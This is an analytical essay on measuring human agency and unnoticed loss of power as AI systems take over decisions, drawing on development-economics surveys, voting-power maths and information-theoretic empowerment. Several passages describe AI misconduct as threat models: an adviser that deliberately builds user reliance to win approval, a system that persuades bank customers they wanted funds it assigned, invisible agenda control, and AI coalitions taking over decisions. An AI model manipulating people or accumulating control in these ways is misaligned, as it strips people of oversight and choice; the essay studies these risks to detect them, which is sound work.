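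In a sense, user feedback also solved the problem, because people posted so many examples of the assistant's absurd praise that OpenAI had to act. Users noticed the change because it was crude and sudden. If an assistant became slightly more agreeable with every update, users would have much less to post about, and their ratings might rise each time.

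## Can agency be measured by asking different questions or watching choices?

Ratings and complaints record what people think of a service. Researchers can instead ask people which decisions they make, or watch what they will give up to keep making a decision themselves. Development researchers, who study poverty and how people escape it, have long used both methods to measure *agency*, the ability to act on behalf of what one values. They do so because many of the women they interview have little power at home and may not report lacking it.

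"Who chose your pension fund?" has a checkable factual answer, while "How much say did you have?" calls for a judgement and "Are you happy with your say?" calls for a feeling. The contented 80-year-old teacher, whose affairs an AI system runs, might sincerely answer that the system chose the fund, that she had plenty of say, and that she is very happy with her say, but only the first answer would alert anyone to her disempowerment.

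### Does the choice exist?

In the World Bank working paper *Measuring Empowerment in Practice*, Alsop and Heinsohn (2005) define empowerment as the capacity to turn choices into the actions and outcomes one wants. They measure it by whether a person has a choice, whether she uses it, and whether it brings the result she wanted. One of their examples is a woman in Benin who wanted to send her daughters to school. No law prevented her, but her husband thought it a poor investment and the school's staff discouraged her. To measure her empowerment, a researcher would check whether there is a school within reach, whether she decides to send the girls, and whether they attend.

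These are mostly questions of fact, but adaptation can affect the last two. If the mother had come to believe that girls don't need schooling, she would not try to enrol them, and the researcher would record an available but unused choice. He would record the same for a mother who had good reasons to teach her daughters at home. Achievement depends on what the person wants, so someone who has stopped wanting much can achieve all of it. Alsop and Heinsohn mention in a footnote that tradition or intimidation can manipulate people's preferences. They also recommend measuring people's capacity to imagine alternatives. This would help, but they admit that this capacity is harder to quantify than literacy.

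Whether the choice exists does not depend on what anyone wants. The teacher cannot overrule her system or leave it, so she fails this step however pleased she is.

But a choice can exist only on paper. To get a bank loan for an irrigation system, a farmer in India who could not read had to complete 20 forms, offer all his land as security and find a lawyer to confirm that he owned it. Also in India, an elected member of a village council, who came from a low-status group, told researchers that he had no powers. He and other members went along with whatever the dominant caste decided, because many of them depended on it for work. An official who checked only whether he had a vote and cast it would have counted him as empowered.

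### Who has the final say?

A more common method is to ask who decides. Some of the Demographic and Health Surveys, which run in many poorer countries, include questions about who in the family has the final say on a woman's health care, large and daily purchases, visits to relatives and what to cook. The questions also cover who decides how to use the money she earns.

A wife who is glad that her husband handles the money can still report that he handles it, so adaptation has little effect on her answer. Vaz, Pratley and Alkire (2015), in *Measuring Women’s Autonomy in Chad Using the Relative Autonomy Index*, consider it a weakness that questions about who decides ignore whether a woman wants to decide. A woman in Chad may choose to stay out of large household purchases because she doesn't care about them. The objection is fair if the aim is to find women whom somebody is holding back, but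 a question whose answer doesn't depend on whether people mind losing power is useful for finding losses they accept.

Answers to "who decides?" are less factual than they look, though. In 2006, Sharon Ghuman and colleagues compared husbands' answers with their wives' in five Asian countries and found little agreement. Perhaps the wife raised the subject, the husband chose the date, and both remember deciding. "We decide together" can also mean anything from a long discussion to the husband telling his wife afterwards what he decided.

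In *Measuring Women's Agency*, Donald, Koolwal and colleagues (2017) treat disagreement between spouses over who makes decisions as a possible source of information about how couples act on their goals. Some of the same researchers later analysed couples' answers from 23 African countries. When wives said they had more say than their husbands reported, children tended to be better off, especially in girls' health, but the wives reported more emotional abuse. Those couples may have been struggling over power, which an interviewer who spoke to only one spouse would have missed. If both spouses agree that the husband decides everything, there is no disagreement to detect, but the wife's own answer already shows who has the power.

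In 2007 Solava Ibrahim and Sabina Alkire proposed a short list of agency questions that could be used in any country. One, for people who do not make a given decision, is whether they could if they wanted to. This roughly separates delegation from disempowerment, since somebody who delegates can take the decision back. Another is whether people like the respondent can generally change things in their community.

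Both questions require people to judge something they may never have done. The teacher, who has never tried to take over her savings, might say that she could. A customer who switched the system off for a week last month would know from experience. A sincere "yes" can therefore come from someone who has tested her power or from someone who lost it years ago without noticing.

Delegation also makes agency harder to measure. *Concepts and Measures of Agency* (Alkire, 2008) draws on Sen's distinction between direct control and effective power. *Direct control* means making the choices and controlling the procedure oneself. *Effective power* means being able to get the results one has chosen, even if someone else carries out the choice. A person with a good accountant has little direct control over her tax return but a lot of effective power. Most existing measures capture control, so they would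 wrongly count her as weak. Effective power is harder to measure because the researcher has to predict what other people would do, and Alkire notes that people may not recognise the power they have. Presumably, they may also believe they have power they have lost.

### An index of empowerment

The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index, launched in 2012, combines questions of all these kinds. The US government commissioned it to monitor a programme on farming and hunger in 19 countries. Interviewers question the main woman and the main man in each household, separately if possible. *Instructional Guide on the Women’s Empowerment in Agriculture Index* (Alkire, Malapit and colleagues, 2013) sets out ten indicators in five domains. The last column of the table classifies the answers as facts, judgements or feelings.

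| Domain | Indicator | Weight | She falls short if | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Input in decisions | 1/10 | She has little input in farming decisions and does not feel she could make them | Judgement |
| Production | Autonomy | 1/10 | Pressure outweighs her own values | Feeling |
| Resources | Ownership | 1/15 | She owns no substantial asset, alone or jointly | Fact |
| Resources | Buying and selling | 1/15 | She has no part in decisions about farm assets | Fact |
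| Resources | Credit | 1/15 | The household has no credit, or she has no part in decisions about it | Fact |
| Income | Control over its use | 1/5 | She has little or no input | Judgement |
| Leadership | Group membership | 1/10 | She belongs to no group | Fact |
| Leadership | Speaking in public | 1/10 | She is not comfortable doing it | Feeling |
| Time | Workload | 1/10 | She worked over 10.5 hours in the previous 24 | Fact |
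| Time | Leisure | 1/10 | She rates her satisfaction with it below 5 | Feeling |

Facts carry 40% of the weight, and judgements and feelings carry 30% each. The facts are also self-reported, since interviewers do not inspect title deeds. A woman counts as empowered if her weighted score reaches 80%.

A hypothetical farmer's wife owns nothing and has no part in selling assets or borrowing, so she loses the whole resources domain, worth 20% of the score. But she belongs to a prayer group, worked nine hours yesterday, is satisfied with her free time and speaks up at meetings. She does her farm work the way she thinks is right. Her husband makes the decisions, but she believes she could decide which crops to grow, what inputs to buy and whether to take a paid job. Her score is exactly 80%, so she counts as empowered.

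If she is wrong about what she could decide, her score should fall by another 30%, to 50%. Nobody will find out unless she tries to make those decisions, and she has no reason to try if she is content.

The designers knew about this danger. In *The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index*, Alkire, Meinzen-Dick and colleagues (2012) note that some researchers distrust self-reports because adaptive preferences may bias them. They reply that empowerment is so individual that leaving out people's own reports might undermine the exercise. Including facts alongside these reports is a sensible compromise. A 23-year-old Bangladeshi woman told their interviewers that she belonged to no group and was "not interested in any group". Her lack of interest would not affect her score on the group membership indicator, because it records whether she is a member.

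One woman explained that she was a woman and only did household work, which sounds like adaptation to a narrow role. The index would give the same mark to someone who hates meetings. It can show that a woman belongs to no group, but somebody still has to talk to her to learn whether that matters.

A separate part of the index compares each woman with the man in her household. He is a useful benchmark, as the widowers were in Sen's Bengal example, because men usually kept the power that women lacked. If a couple handed all their decisions to an AI system at the same time, their scores would be equal, and the comparison would not show that both had lost power.

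### Whose reasons are you acting on?

The autonomy indicator uses the *Relative Autonomy Index*, which comes from self-determination theory. Interviewers ask how far a person acts in some part of life from each of three motives, and score each answer from 1 to 4:

RAI = 3A − I − 2E

A stands for acting on her own values, I for acting to please others or avoid blame, and E for acting to gain a reward or avoid punishment. The index runs from −9 to 9, and a positive score means her own values outweigh the pressure.

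Vaz and colleagues give the example of Miriam, a factory worker whose family pushed hard for her to take the job. She finds it dangerous and boring, and does it only for the wage and for prestige at home. She scores 4 for E, 3 for I and 1 for A, which gives 3 − 3 − 8 = −8.

The teacher lets the AI system run her affairs because she thinks it best, and she feels no pressure from anyone. She scores 4 for A and 1 for each of the others, or 12 − 1 − 2 = 9. This is the highest possible score, even though she has no way out of the arrangement. Like the questionnaires on psychological needs, the index can identify a person who complies under pressure but not one who has come to endorse the arrangement.

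She might not even be asked. *Measuring Autonomy* (Vaz, Alkire and colleagues, 2019) analysed a Bangladeshi survey in which only people who made decisions in a domain answered the questions about it. In that survey, 5,168 women answered about minor household spending, but only 1,525 about protecting themselves from violence. A survey of savers that followed the same rule would drop each customer once she handed over her savings, and could report steady autonomy among the shrinking number remaining.

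The survey in Chad avoided this by also asking people why they did *not* do things. It collected answers from 629 women about making major household purchases and from 4,559 about not making them. This can separate women who stay out willingly from women who feel excluded. But adaptation can also affect these answers, as Vaz and colleagues recognise. Men who felt more autonomous about being out of work tended to be less satisfied with their lives. The researchers suggest that men who had been jobless for longer might have adapted to their new status, in which case their autonomy scores would have risen because they had got used to a loss.

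The validation results are mixed. In Bangladesh, answers about the same motive were highly consistent across related decisions, and a statistical test separated the three motives as the theory predicts. But women who reported acting under pressure also tended to report acting on their own values, most strongly for running a business, where the correlation was 0.33. Vaz and colleagues suggest that women in Bangladesh may adopt social norms as their own values. If so, adaptation directly raises A, the part of the index with the largest weight. A less worrying explanation they also mention is that people do productive work both for money and because they believe in it.

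The index correlates only weakly with whether people have a say. In Bangladesh, its correlation with whether a person makes decisions, or feels able to, was 0.1 or less in 24 of 26 comparisons. It correlated more strongly with people's satisfaction with their own decisions, averaging 0.38 for men and 0.32 for women. Vaz and colleagues conclude that the index adds information that other measures lack, which is plausible. But everyone who answered already made decisions in the domain, so having a say probably varied too little for a strong correlation to appear. The Chadian survey found no significant correlation between the index and people's own ratings of their agency. Neither result gives officials much reason to treat a high score as evidence of power.

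### Watching what people give up

Choices with money at stake seem harder to distort than answers to questions. Ingvild Almås and colleagues (2018) had women in poor households in urban Macedonia choose between payments to themselves and payments to their husbands. They measured each woman's power by how much she would give up to receive the money herself. For example, a woman who chose 500 denars for herself over 600 for her husband would be giving up 100 denars for control of the money.

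Almås and colleagues interpreted a *low* price as a sign of power. If a woman already has a say over the household's money, it matters less who receives it. They could test this because the government had introduced a grant for families whose children attended secondary school, and had randomly chosen which municipalities would pay it to mothers and which to household heads. Women in municipalities that paid mothers were willing to give up less, which is consistent with this interpretation.

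The comparison is informative because the women were randomly assigned, so the two groups had presumably adapted to the same extent beforehand. Random assignment does not help interpret an individual woman's choice, however. A wife who is happy never to touch the money will pay nothing to receive it, and so will a wife who already manages all of it. A third may pay nothing because her husband would take the cash anyway.

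Seema Jayachandran and colleagues tested a choice of this kind, along with many survey questions, against long interviews with 209 women in the Indian state of Haryana. Five well-chosen questions predicted the interviewers' assessments about as well as the entire questionnaire, and the choice between payments predicted them less well. The interviews are an imperfect standard, but the result suggests that behaviour is not always better evidence than what people say.

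Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz (2014) tested whether people value decision rights for their own sake. In their experiment, one participant could keep the right to choose a project or hand it to another. Whoever held the right also chose how much effort to put in, and more effort made success more likely but cost money. The first participant stated the minimum effort the other would have to put in for her to hand over the right. At that minimum, she was indifferent between two gambles, one in which she kept the right and one in which she gave it up.

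Later, participants put a cash value on each of the two gambles with no decision attached. Suppose a participant valued the gamble she would have kept at 50 points and the one she demanded in exchange for giving up the decision at 58. She had earlier treated the two as equal when the first came with the right to decide, so that right must have been worth 8 points to her. On average, the gamble people demanded was worth about 17% more than the one they gave up.

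In another study, David Owens and colleagues (2014) let people bet either on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's. Based on their stated beliefs about who would be right, participants would have bet on themselves 56% of the time if they had cared only about money. They actually did so 65% of the time, and on average gave up between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings to stay in control.

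These results count against the idea that people give up control as soon as keeping it costs them something. But the decisions were small and new, and participants set a price on the right to decide while they still had it, rather than after living without it for ten years.

### When the decision goes to a machine

The work on algorithms mostly measures whether people will hand over a decision, not how much they would pay to keep it. In an experiment by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues (2018), participants forecast students' test scores and could choose to rely on a statistical model. Just under half chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with about 70% when they could adjust them slightly. It made little difference whether the limit on adjustments was two, five or ten percentile points.

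People may therefore be seeking the feeling of control. A bank could let its customers adjust a portfolio by two percentage points in either direction, and many who had refused the system might then accept it. If researchers asked these customers what they would pay for full control, they might offer little because this small adjustment had already satisfied their wish for it.

Cathérine Candrian and Anne Scherer reported in 2022 that participants were more willing to delegate to an AI than to another person, especially when they stood to lose money. People may keep decisions partly to avoid being let down by someone else, and they may not expect a machine to let them down. AI systems have also become far more capable since these experiments. Someone who chose to make a forecast themselves in 2018 rather than delegate it to a simple statistical model might sensibly delegate it to a 2026 model.

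Researchers could run Bartling's design with an AI system in place of the second participant. People would state how often the system had to succeed before they would hand over the decision, then value the same gambles with no decision attached. Comparing the two answers would separate people's wish to decide from their doubts about the system's competence.

### What a low price means

That separation matters because people can give control away cheaply for opposite reasons. In the earlier model of her reflection, the teacher valued a way of life at G + w × C, with w as her weight on control. Running her own affairs gave her G = 6 and C = 8, and under the AI system C was 2. The most she would pay to take control back, in points of G, is the difference between the two values:

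P = (6 + 8w) − (G + 2w) = 6 + 6w − G

| Case | w | G under the AI | Price of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| She cares about control, and the system is fairly good | 0.3 | 7 | 0.8 |
| She has stopped caring, and the system is fairly good | 0.1 | 7 | −0.4 |
| She cares as much as ever, and the system is excellent | 0.3 | 8.2 | −0.4 |

A person with a negative price would take control back only if someone paid her. Her price could be negative because she has adapted to losing control or because she has good reason to trust the system, and a study that recorded only the price could mistake one reason for the other.

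Bartling's method could distinguish the last two rows because it measures w separately, but it would not show whether a low w is new. Some people have never enjoyed managing money, and their indifference at 80 is no sign of adaptation if they were equally indifferent at 30. Only a measurement from before the handover could show whether w had fallen. Her trust might also be misplaced. If she believes that G is 8.2 when it is really 7, she will name the same price as someone who has an excellent system. To detect the mistake, the researcher would have to compare the system's results with her belief.

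The price people put on control also depends on how researchers ask, because people often demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to acquire it. At 65 the teacher might have wanted £500 a year to give up control of her savings, and at 80 she might offer £100 to get it back, without having adapted at all. Poorer people also offer less for most things. A fall in the price over time is better evidence of adaptation than a low price, provided the researchers offer the same trade each time and the system has not improved.

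### Asking people about AI

The questions that best withstand adaptation in households have counterparts for AI. An interviewer could ask the teacher who chose her current investments, when she last changed one, whether she has ever reversed one of the system's decisions, and whom she would call to do so. She could be perfectly content and still answer that the system chose them, that she has not changed one for years, that she has never reversed a decision, and that she has no idea whom to call. These answers would be a reason to check whether she could still intervene, but they would not prove that anything was wrong, since a careful delegator may also have left a good system alone for years.

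Such questions work only if people know who decided. A wife generally knows whether her husband bought the cow, but a tenant may not know whether a council officer or a program calculated her benefit. If the letter carries the officer's name, she will probably say the officer did, and he may believe so too. An officer who approves every figure on his screen because he has no time to check resembles the council member in India who had a vote but no power.

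Ignorance can make a survey show the opposite of the real trend, as with the underpaid tenants' complaints. Suppose programs make 40% of a bank's lending decisions and 90% of the applicants concerned know it. In a survey, 36% of applicants will say a program decided. If programs later make 90% of the decisions but only 30% of those applicants realise it, the figure falls to 27%. With married couples, one spouse's answers can be checked against the other's, but here the second witness is the bank. Interviewers could at least offer "don't know" as an answer and publish how many people choose it. A rise in the share of applicants who can't say who refused them would be worth knowing about even if none of them objected.

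People can also be wrong about decisions they do make. The participants in Jakesch's experiment wrote their own posts with help from an assistant that favored one side, and they would probably have said that they decided what to write. The question of who decided has no simple factual answer when a person picks from three options that a system chose and described.

Finally, these tools cover the respondent's own life better than her society. ZEF's policy brief *Measuring women's empowerment* notes that existing measures are designed mainly to capture change in individuals and households, and rarely capture changes in institutions, policies or the allocation of resources. A citizen may know who runs her household but not how much of her government's budget an AI system drafted, or whether the minister who signed it could have written a different one.

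## Can power be measured without asking anyone how they feel?

A formal measure of power is based on what would happen if people acted differently, for instance if a committee member changed her vote or a customer gave her bank another instruction. Whoever calculates it needs an accurate description of the rules and the options, but does not need to know whether anyone is content. Such measures are therefore attractive for finding losses of power that nobody reports. Their drawback is that someone other than the person concerned has to decide what counts as power.

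### Who can settle a decision?

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, to examine which groups can settle a decision. A *decisive coalition* is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a collective decision, and it is *minimal* if it would no longer be decisive after losing any member. On a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions.

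The model has three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how many members the minimal ones have, and who those members are. It also covers three ways AI could reduce human agency. In *human disenfranchisement*, fewer humans take part in a decision, as when a council replaces its benefits panel with a program. In *AI enfranchisement*, AI systems join the groups that decide. In *agenda control*, humans still decide, but AI systems shape which options reach them.

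AI enfranchisement can reduce people's power without taking away anybody's vote. A measure associated with the lawyer John Banzhaf shows this. In the 1960s, Banzhaf pointed out that some members of a county board in New York State could never affect a result, even though they had votes. A member is *pivotal* when her vote decides the result, given how the others have voted. Her Banzhaf power is the share of all possible combinations of the others' votes in which she is pivotal.

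A member of the committee of five is pivotal when exactly two of the other four members vote yes. This happens in 6 of the 2⁴ = 16 ways those four can vote, so her power is 6/16 = 0.375.

Now suppose the council gives an AI system a bloc of four votes, five people have one vote each, and a motion needs five of the nine votes to pass. For any one participant, the other five can vote in 2⁵ = 32 ways. A person is pivotal only when the others have cast exactly four yes votes. That happens if the AI votes yes and the other four people vote no, or the other way round, so her power is 2/32. The AI is pivotal unless all five people agree.

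| | Five people | Five people and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Votes per person | 1 | 1 |
| Votes needed | 3 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
| Each person's power | 6/16 = 0.375 | 2/32 = 0.0625 |
| The AI's power | – | 30/32 = 0.9375 |
| Minimal decisive coalitions | Any three people (10) | The AI and any one person (5), or all five people (1) |

Each person has lost five-sixths of her power, but anyone who votes with the AI now wins, so a member who usually agrees with it may be delighted with the change.

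Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. If the AI had six votes out of eleven, it would form that coalition by itself. Recognising the danger requires knowing who is in the coalition as well as how many minimal coalitions there are, since a jury that must be unanimous also has only one, made up of all the jurors.

In RAND's 2026 interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux gives several reasons people might be unable to return from such a state. The AI systems would have to decide to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing the systems from so many institutions would be costly.

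These calculations are accurate only if they correctly describe who decides. Suppose the AI has no votes, but three of the five members always vote as the same assistant advises. The calculation still gives each member a power of 0.375. In practice the assistant controls a majority and the other two members have no power, although the minutes show five people voting. An investigator could compare the votes with the advice, but the record would look the same if the members had thought hard and agreed with good advice.

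Voting power also doesn't show who controls the agenda. Suppose the committee has to decide what to do with a vacant plot, and its members rank the proposals as follows.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Park | Flats | Car park |
| 2 | Flats | Car park | Park |
| 1 | Car park | Park | Flats |

The park beats the flats by three votes to two, the flats beat the car park by four to one, and the car park beats the park by three to two. An AI system that picks which two proposals go to a vote can therefore make any of the three win. A majority votes for the winner every time, and each member's Banzhaf power stays the same. Boudreaux calls agenda control "practically invisible" because people don't learn about the options that the AI excludes. To detect it here, somebody would need a list of the proposals that never reached the committee.

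Another criticism is that the Banzhaf measure treats all combinations of votes as equally likely, but real voters follow parties and friends. Andrew Gelman and colleagues found in 2004 that measures of this kind fit real elections badly. This is a serious fault for predicting who will cast the deciding vote. It matters less here, and may even help, because the measure counts what people could do with their votes, including things they no longer want to do.

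### How much can a person's actions change?

The contented 80-year-old teacher lost control of her savings without any vote. A measure from research on animals and robots fits her case better. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, define *empowerment* as the most information an agent could send from its actions to its own senses through the world around it. In symbols,

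E = max I(A; S)

where A is what the agent does, S is what it later perceives, and I is the *mutual information* between them, which is how much knowing one would tell an observer about the other. The maximum is over all the ways in which the agent could choose its actions. The unit is the bit, which corresponds to one reliable choice between two results.

Someone with four buttons, each of which reliably produces a different result, has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If all four buttons do the same thing, she has none. *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), opens with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no wine to open, because it gives them an option they might want.

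An agent's empowerment does not depend on what it actually does. Klyubin and colleagues compare the calculation to removing a robot's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. The teacher's contentment therefore doesn't affect the result. If nothing she could say, sign or press would change how the company invests her savings, her empowerment over them is zero. A customer who never touches her account but could move it between eight funds has 3 bits of empowerment.

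Unreliable options count for less. Suppose a form asks a tenant whether the council should pay her rent directly to the landlord, and the council's system reverses her answer a quarter of the time. Her empowerment is

1 − h(0.25) = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits

where h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) measures the uncertainty that the reversals create. This may look harsh, since she gets what she asked for three times out of four. But a system that ignored the form and tossed a coin would give her what she asked for half the time.

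Anyone using the measure has to choose a time period to measure over. If the company accepts new instructions once a year, the teacher may have no empowerment over the next month but some over the next year. The measure also counts only influence that the person can perceive. If a bank stopped sending statements, its customers' empowerment would fall even if the bank still carried out every instruction. That seems reasonable, because people who cannot see the results of their choices cannot easily correct those choices.

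The most important weakness is that having many possible outcomes is different from having a choice between valuable ones. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares two ways a machine could respond to a user who has three turns and might hold any of four goals.

In one case, the user has seven on/off switches and can flip one or none each turn. That gives her eight options a turn, or 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits over three turns. The switches have nothing to do with her goals, and she cannot reach any goal. In the other case, the switches are frozen, but she can reach whichever of four goals she likes. She can do so on any one of the three turns or never, so there are 13 possible histories, or log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits.

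An AI system that tried to maximise the teacher's empowerment would give her the useless switches. A bank could similarly raise her empowerment by letting her choose the colours, charts and alert sounds in its app, even as it took away her choice of funds, which she might care about.

Reliable influence can also produce the wrong results. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a user with two possible goals who achieves whichever one she pursues 90% of the time. If somebody rewires the machine so that pursuing each goal achieves the other, she never gets what she wants. But an observer watching the results could still learn 0.9 bits about which goal she was pursuing, the same amount as before.

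Empowerment is a rough guide to useful influence even when nothing has been set up to mislead. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 situations each, in which every outcome was a possible goal and nobody had rewired anything. For each situation, they calculated empowerment and how much the results revealed about the person's goal. The two scores tended to rise and fall together, but the same situation scored highest on both in only 57.8% of the environments.

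### Whose goals should count?

To distinguish a choice of funds from a choice of colours, a measure of power has to take account of a person's goals. Her present goals are the obvious ones to use, but they may have adapted to what she can get. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) uses the goals she had at the start.

Oberman's model concerns an AI that can only give advice, which many people would consider safe because the user can ignore it. The model tracks ε, the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. It changes from one round to the next according to

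ε(t + 1) = (1 − δ)ε(t) + η(1 − ε(t))

where η is how strongly the adviser's message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. For the driver who has followed a satnav for ten years, ε is close to 1.

The index of disempowerment at time t is

Dis(t) = V_alone(x₀) − E[V(t)]

Here V_alone(x₀) is what the person could have attained from her starting position, x₀, with no adviser. E[V(t)] is what she can expect to attain from where she is now, given how the adviser actually behaves. Her initial goals determine both values.

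Oberman shows that the index is the sum of two losses minus a credit. *Displacement* is what a person loses by having moved to a worse position. The *channel loss* is the gap between what she could secure on her own from her present position and what she can still guarantee whatever the adviser says. The *benevolence credit* is how much better the actual adviser treats her than the worst possible one would.

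Suppose the teacher's savings system only advises her and she still places the orders herself. The table gives invented values, all judged by what she wanted at 65.

| What she can attain | Value |
|---|---|
| Alone, from her position at 65 | 10 |
| Alone, from her position at 80 | 9 |
| At 80, guaranteed whatever the system advises | 4 |
| At 80, with the system as it actually behaves | 8.5 |

Displacement is 10 − 9 = 1, perhaps because she followed advice to buy a fund that is expensive to leave. The channel loss is 9 − 4 = 5, and the benevolence credit is 8.5 − 4 = 4.5. The index is therefore 1 + 5 − 4.5 = 1.5.

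If the system were so good that she could expect 11, the credit would be 7 and the index would be −1, as though she had gained power, but she could still guarantee only 4. Oberman connects the guarantee with Pettit's account of freedom. Because good treatment can cancel the channel loss in the total, anyone looking for contented disempowerment should report that loss separately.

Oberman's smallest example shows how approval could rise while a person's guaranteed value falls. In each round she does either a hard task she values, worth 1, or an easy one, worth 0. Alone, she would always do the hard task, but an adviser steers her towards the easy one. Her guaranteed value per round is 1 − ε. The adviser earns approval, and people who already defer to it approve more. It can send either the most helpful answer or a slightly less popular message that builds reliance.

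With the numbers Oberman chooses, building reliance is never worthwhile in sessions of up to 15 rounds, but it is in sessions of 16. If the relationship has no fixed end, the formulas imply that the best strategy is to build reliance for 64 rounds, until the person follows the advice about 47% of the time. By then she would approve of the adviser more than at the start, but could guarantee only about 53% of what she originally valued.

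She still values the hard task throughout this example. In the contented case, what people want changes, and Oberman explicitly leaves such changes to future work. Measuring the loss against her initial goals does not fully solve the problem, because the calculation assumes that she still pursues them whenever she acts for herself. If ε is 0.47 but she has come to prefer the easy task, she will choose it in the other 53% of rounds too. She then gets nothing by her original values, but the index still shows a loss of only 0.47.

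It is also unclear whether her original values should take priority over her later ones. The teacher may have wanted high returns at 65 because she planned to travel, and may want a quiet life at 80 for reasons that have nothing to do with the system. An index tied to her earlier goals would count every such change against the adviser. Measuring her power against both sets of goals would at least show how much the result depends on which set is used.

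The model also omits the decay of skills, as Oberman acknowledges. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (Krakauer, 2026) models that decay and finds a tipping point. The more people use a tool, the less they practise, and as they become less competent they are more tempted to use it. In Krakauer's simulations, the competence of someone who never learned the skill collapses once the tool's availability reaches about 38% of its maximum. For someone well trained, the threshold is about 87%. Reducing availability a little afterwards does not bring the skill back. The thresholds depend on the settings Krakauer chose, but the possibility of such a collapse is a problem for Oberman's index, which would credit the teacher at 80 with the financial skills she had at 65.

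Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, avoid choosing between earlier and present goals by counting the many goals a person might have. They regard actual goals as changeable and hard to identify. For each possible goal g, they estimate C(g), the probability that she would reach it if she tried, with a discount for delay. Her power is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)²

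The square gives extra weight to reliable options. Two goals she could certainly reach give 1 bit, while four goals, each of which she would reach half the time, give log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits.

Suppose the teacher has four possible uses for her savings: a steady income, a house by the sea, a gift to her niece or a donation to her old school. At 65 she could have done whichever she chose, so she had log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power. Under a system that nobody can overrule, she gets a steady income whatever she tries to do, so she has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. She still has 0 bits if a steady income is all she now wants. Of the measures considered so far, this one best handles the change in what she wants.

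Heitzig and Potham also combine individual scores in a way that protects the least powerful. In one version, P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−I), with the sum over everyone affected. Two people with 1 bit each have a combined score of 0. If one falls to 0 bits, no increase in the other's power can bring the combined score back to 0. An average could still rise, as in the earlier housing benefit example.

The metric is meant to give AI systems a goal. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier paper by Heitzig and Potham, tested the idea in a simulated grid where a locked door blocked a person's way. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move aside without knowing which square the person wanted to reach.

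Monitoring a society this way is hard because somebody has to list the possible goals. All the goals on the list count equally, so a list with twenty colour schemes and one way to leave the bank would give too much weight to trivial choices, which is the same problem as with the useless switches. The result also depends on a model of how people would pursue goals they may never have considered. Heitzig and Potham warn that a system that relied on such models could end up with convenient but inaccurate ones.

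The metric can also hide dependence, because it counts goals that people can reach with the AI's help. An assistant that would carry out any of sixteen instructions gives its user a score of 4 bits, even if she could carry out none of them alone and the supplier could withdraw the assistant tomorrow. Oberman's worst-case guarantee could be close to zero for the same user. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a system could discourage dependence by assuming a small chance that it will start to act at random or even against people's power. An auditor could adapt this idea by calculating the score with and without the assistant.

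### Do outcomes change when people want something else?

Political scientists measure power more directly by comparing what people want with what they get. In the best-known study of this kind, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) collected 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes to American policy between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether each change took place within four years. They then estimated how strongly adoption depended on the preferences of people with average incomes, affluent people and interest groups.

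On their own, average citizens' preferences predicted policy fairly well, with an estimated effect of 0.64. Once Gilens and Page included the other two groups, it fell to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for affluent people. They concluded that average citizens had little or no independent influence and mostly got what they wanted when richer people wanted it too.

Critics disputed this conclusion. Omar Bashir used simulated data to show that the method could badly underestimate average citizens' influence. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the middle and the rich disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions, and that the rich got their way on 53% of those. Peter Enns argued that the two groups' preferences are similar enough for average citizens to be well represented even if politicians respond only to the affluent. Gilens replied that such representation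 would be a coincidence and would fail whenever the two groups wanted different things.

The disagreement between Enns and Gilens resembles the one over contented disempowerment, since both concern people who get what they want without having caused it. With AI, the match between what people want and what they get need not be a coincidence, because a system can produce it by influencing what they want. Researchers studying responsiveness might then mistake the system's influence over people for people's influence over the system.

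Suppose that half of a bank's customers want a cautious fund and half want an adventurous one. Responsiveness can be defined as

R = P(adventurous fund | wants adventurous) − P(adventurous fund | wants cautious)

At first the bank gives each customer the fund she wants 90% of the time, so R = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Later an AI system assigns the funds by its own criteria, still half to each, and persuades every customer by letter that she wanted the fund she got. R is now 1 − 0 = 1, so the bank appears more responsive than when it was following instructions. If the system puts everyone in the adventurous fund and persuades them all that they wanted it, nobody wants the cautious fund and R cannot be calculated.

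Recording preferences before the decision, as Gilens and Page did, accounts for people who come to accept a result afterwards. It does not help if the system persuades people before it acts. Politicians sometimes do this too. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz found that voters often adopt the policy views of politicians they already support.

A better test is to vary the requests deliberately. A regulator could open 400 test accounts and randomly assign each to request the cautious fund or the adventurous one. The system cannot have shaped these requests, because they were chosen by chance, and they can include requests that contented customers no longer think to make. If both groups end up with the same mix of funds, R is 0, however pleased the real customers are.

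Researchers have used this method on governments. Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu (2016) sent requests for help with welfare payments to more than 2,000 Chinese county governments. About a third replied to the basic request. Threatening collective action or a complaint to higher officials raised the rate by roughly eight to ten percentage points. The experiment showed what kind of pressure officials responded to, which a satisfaction survey could not have shown. However, it measured replies, and a reply is much less than a change in policy.

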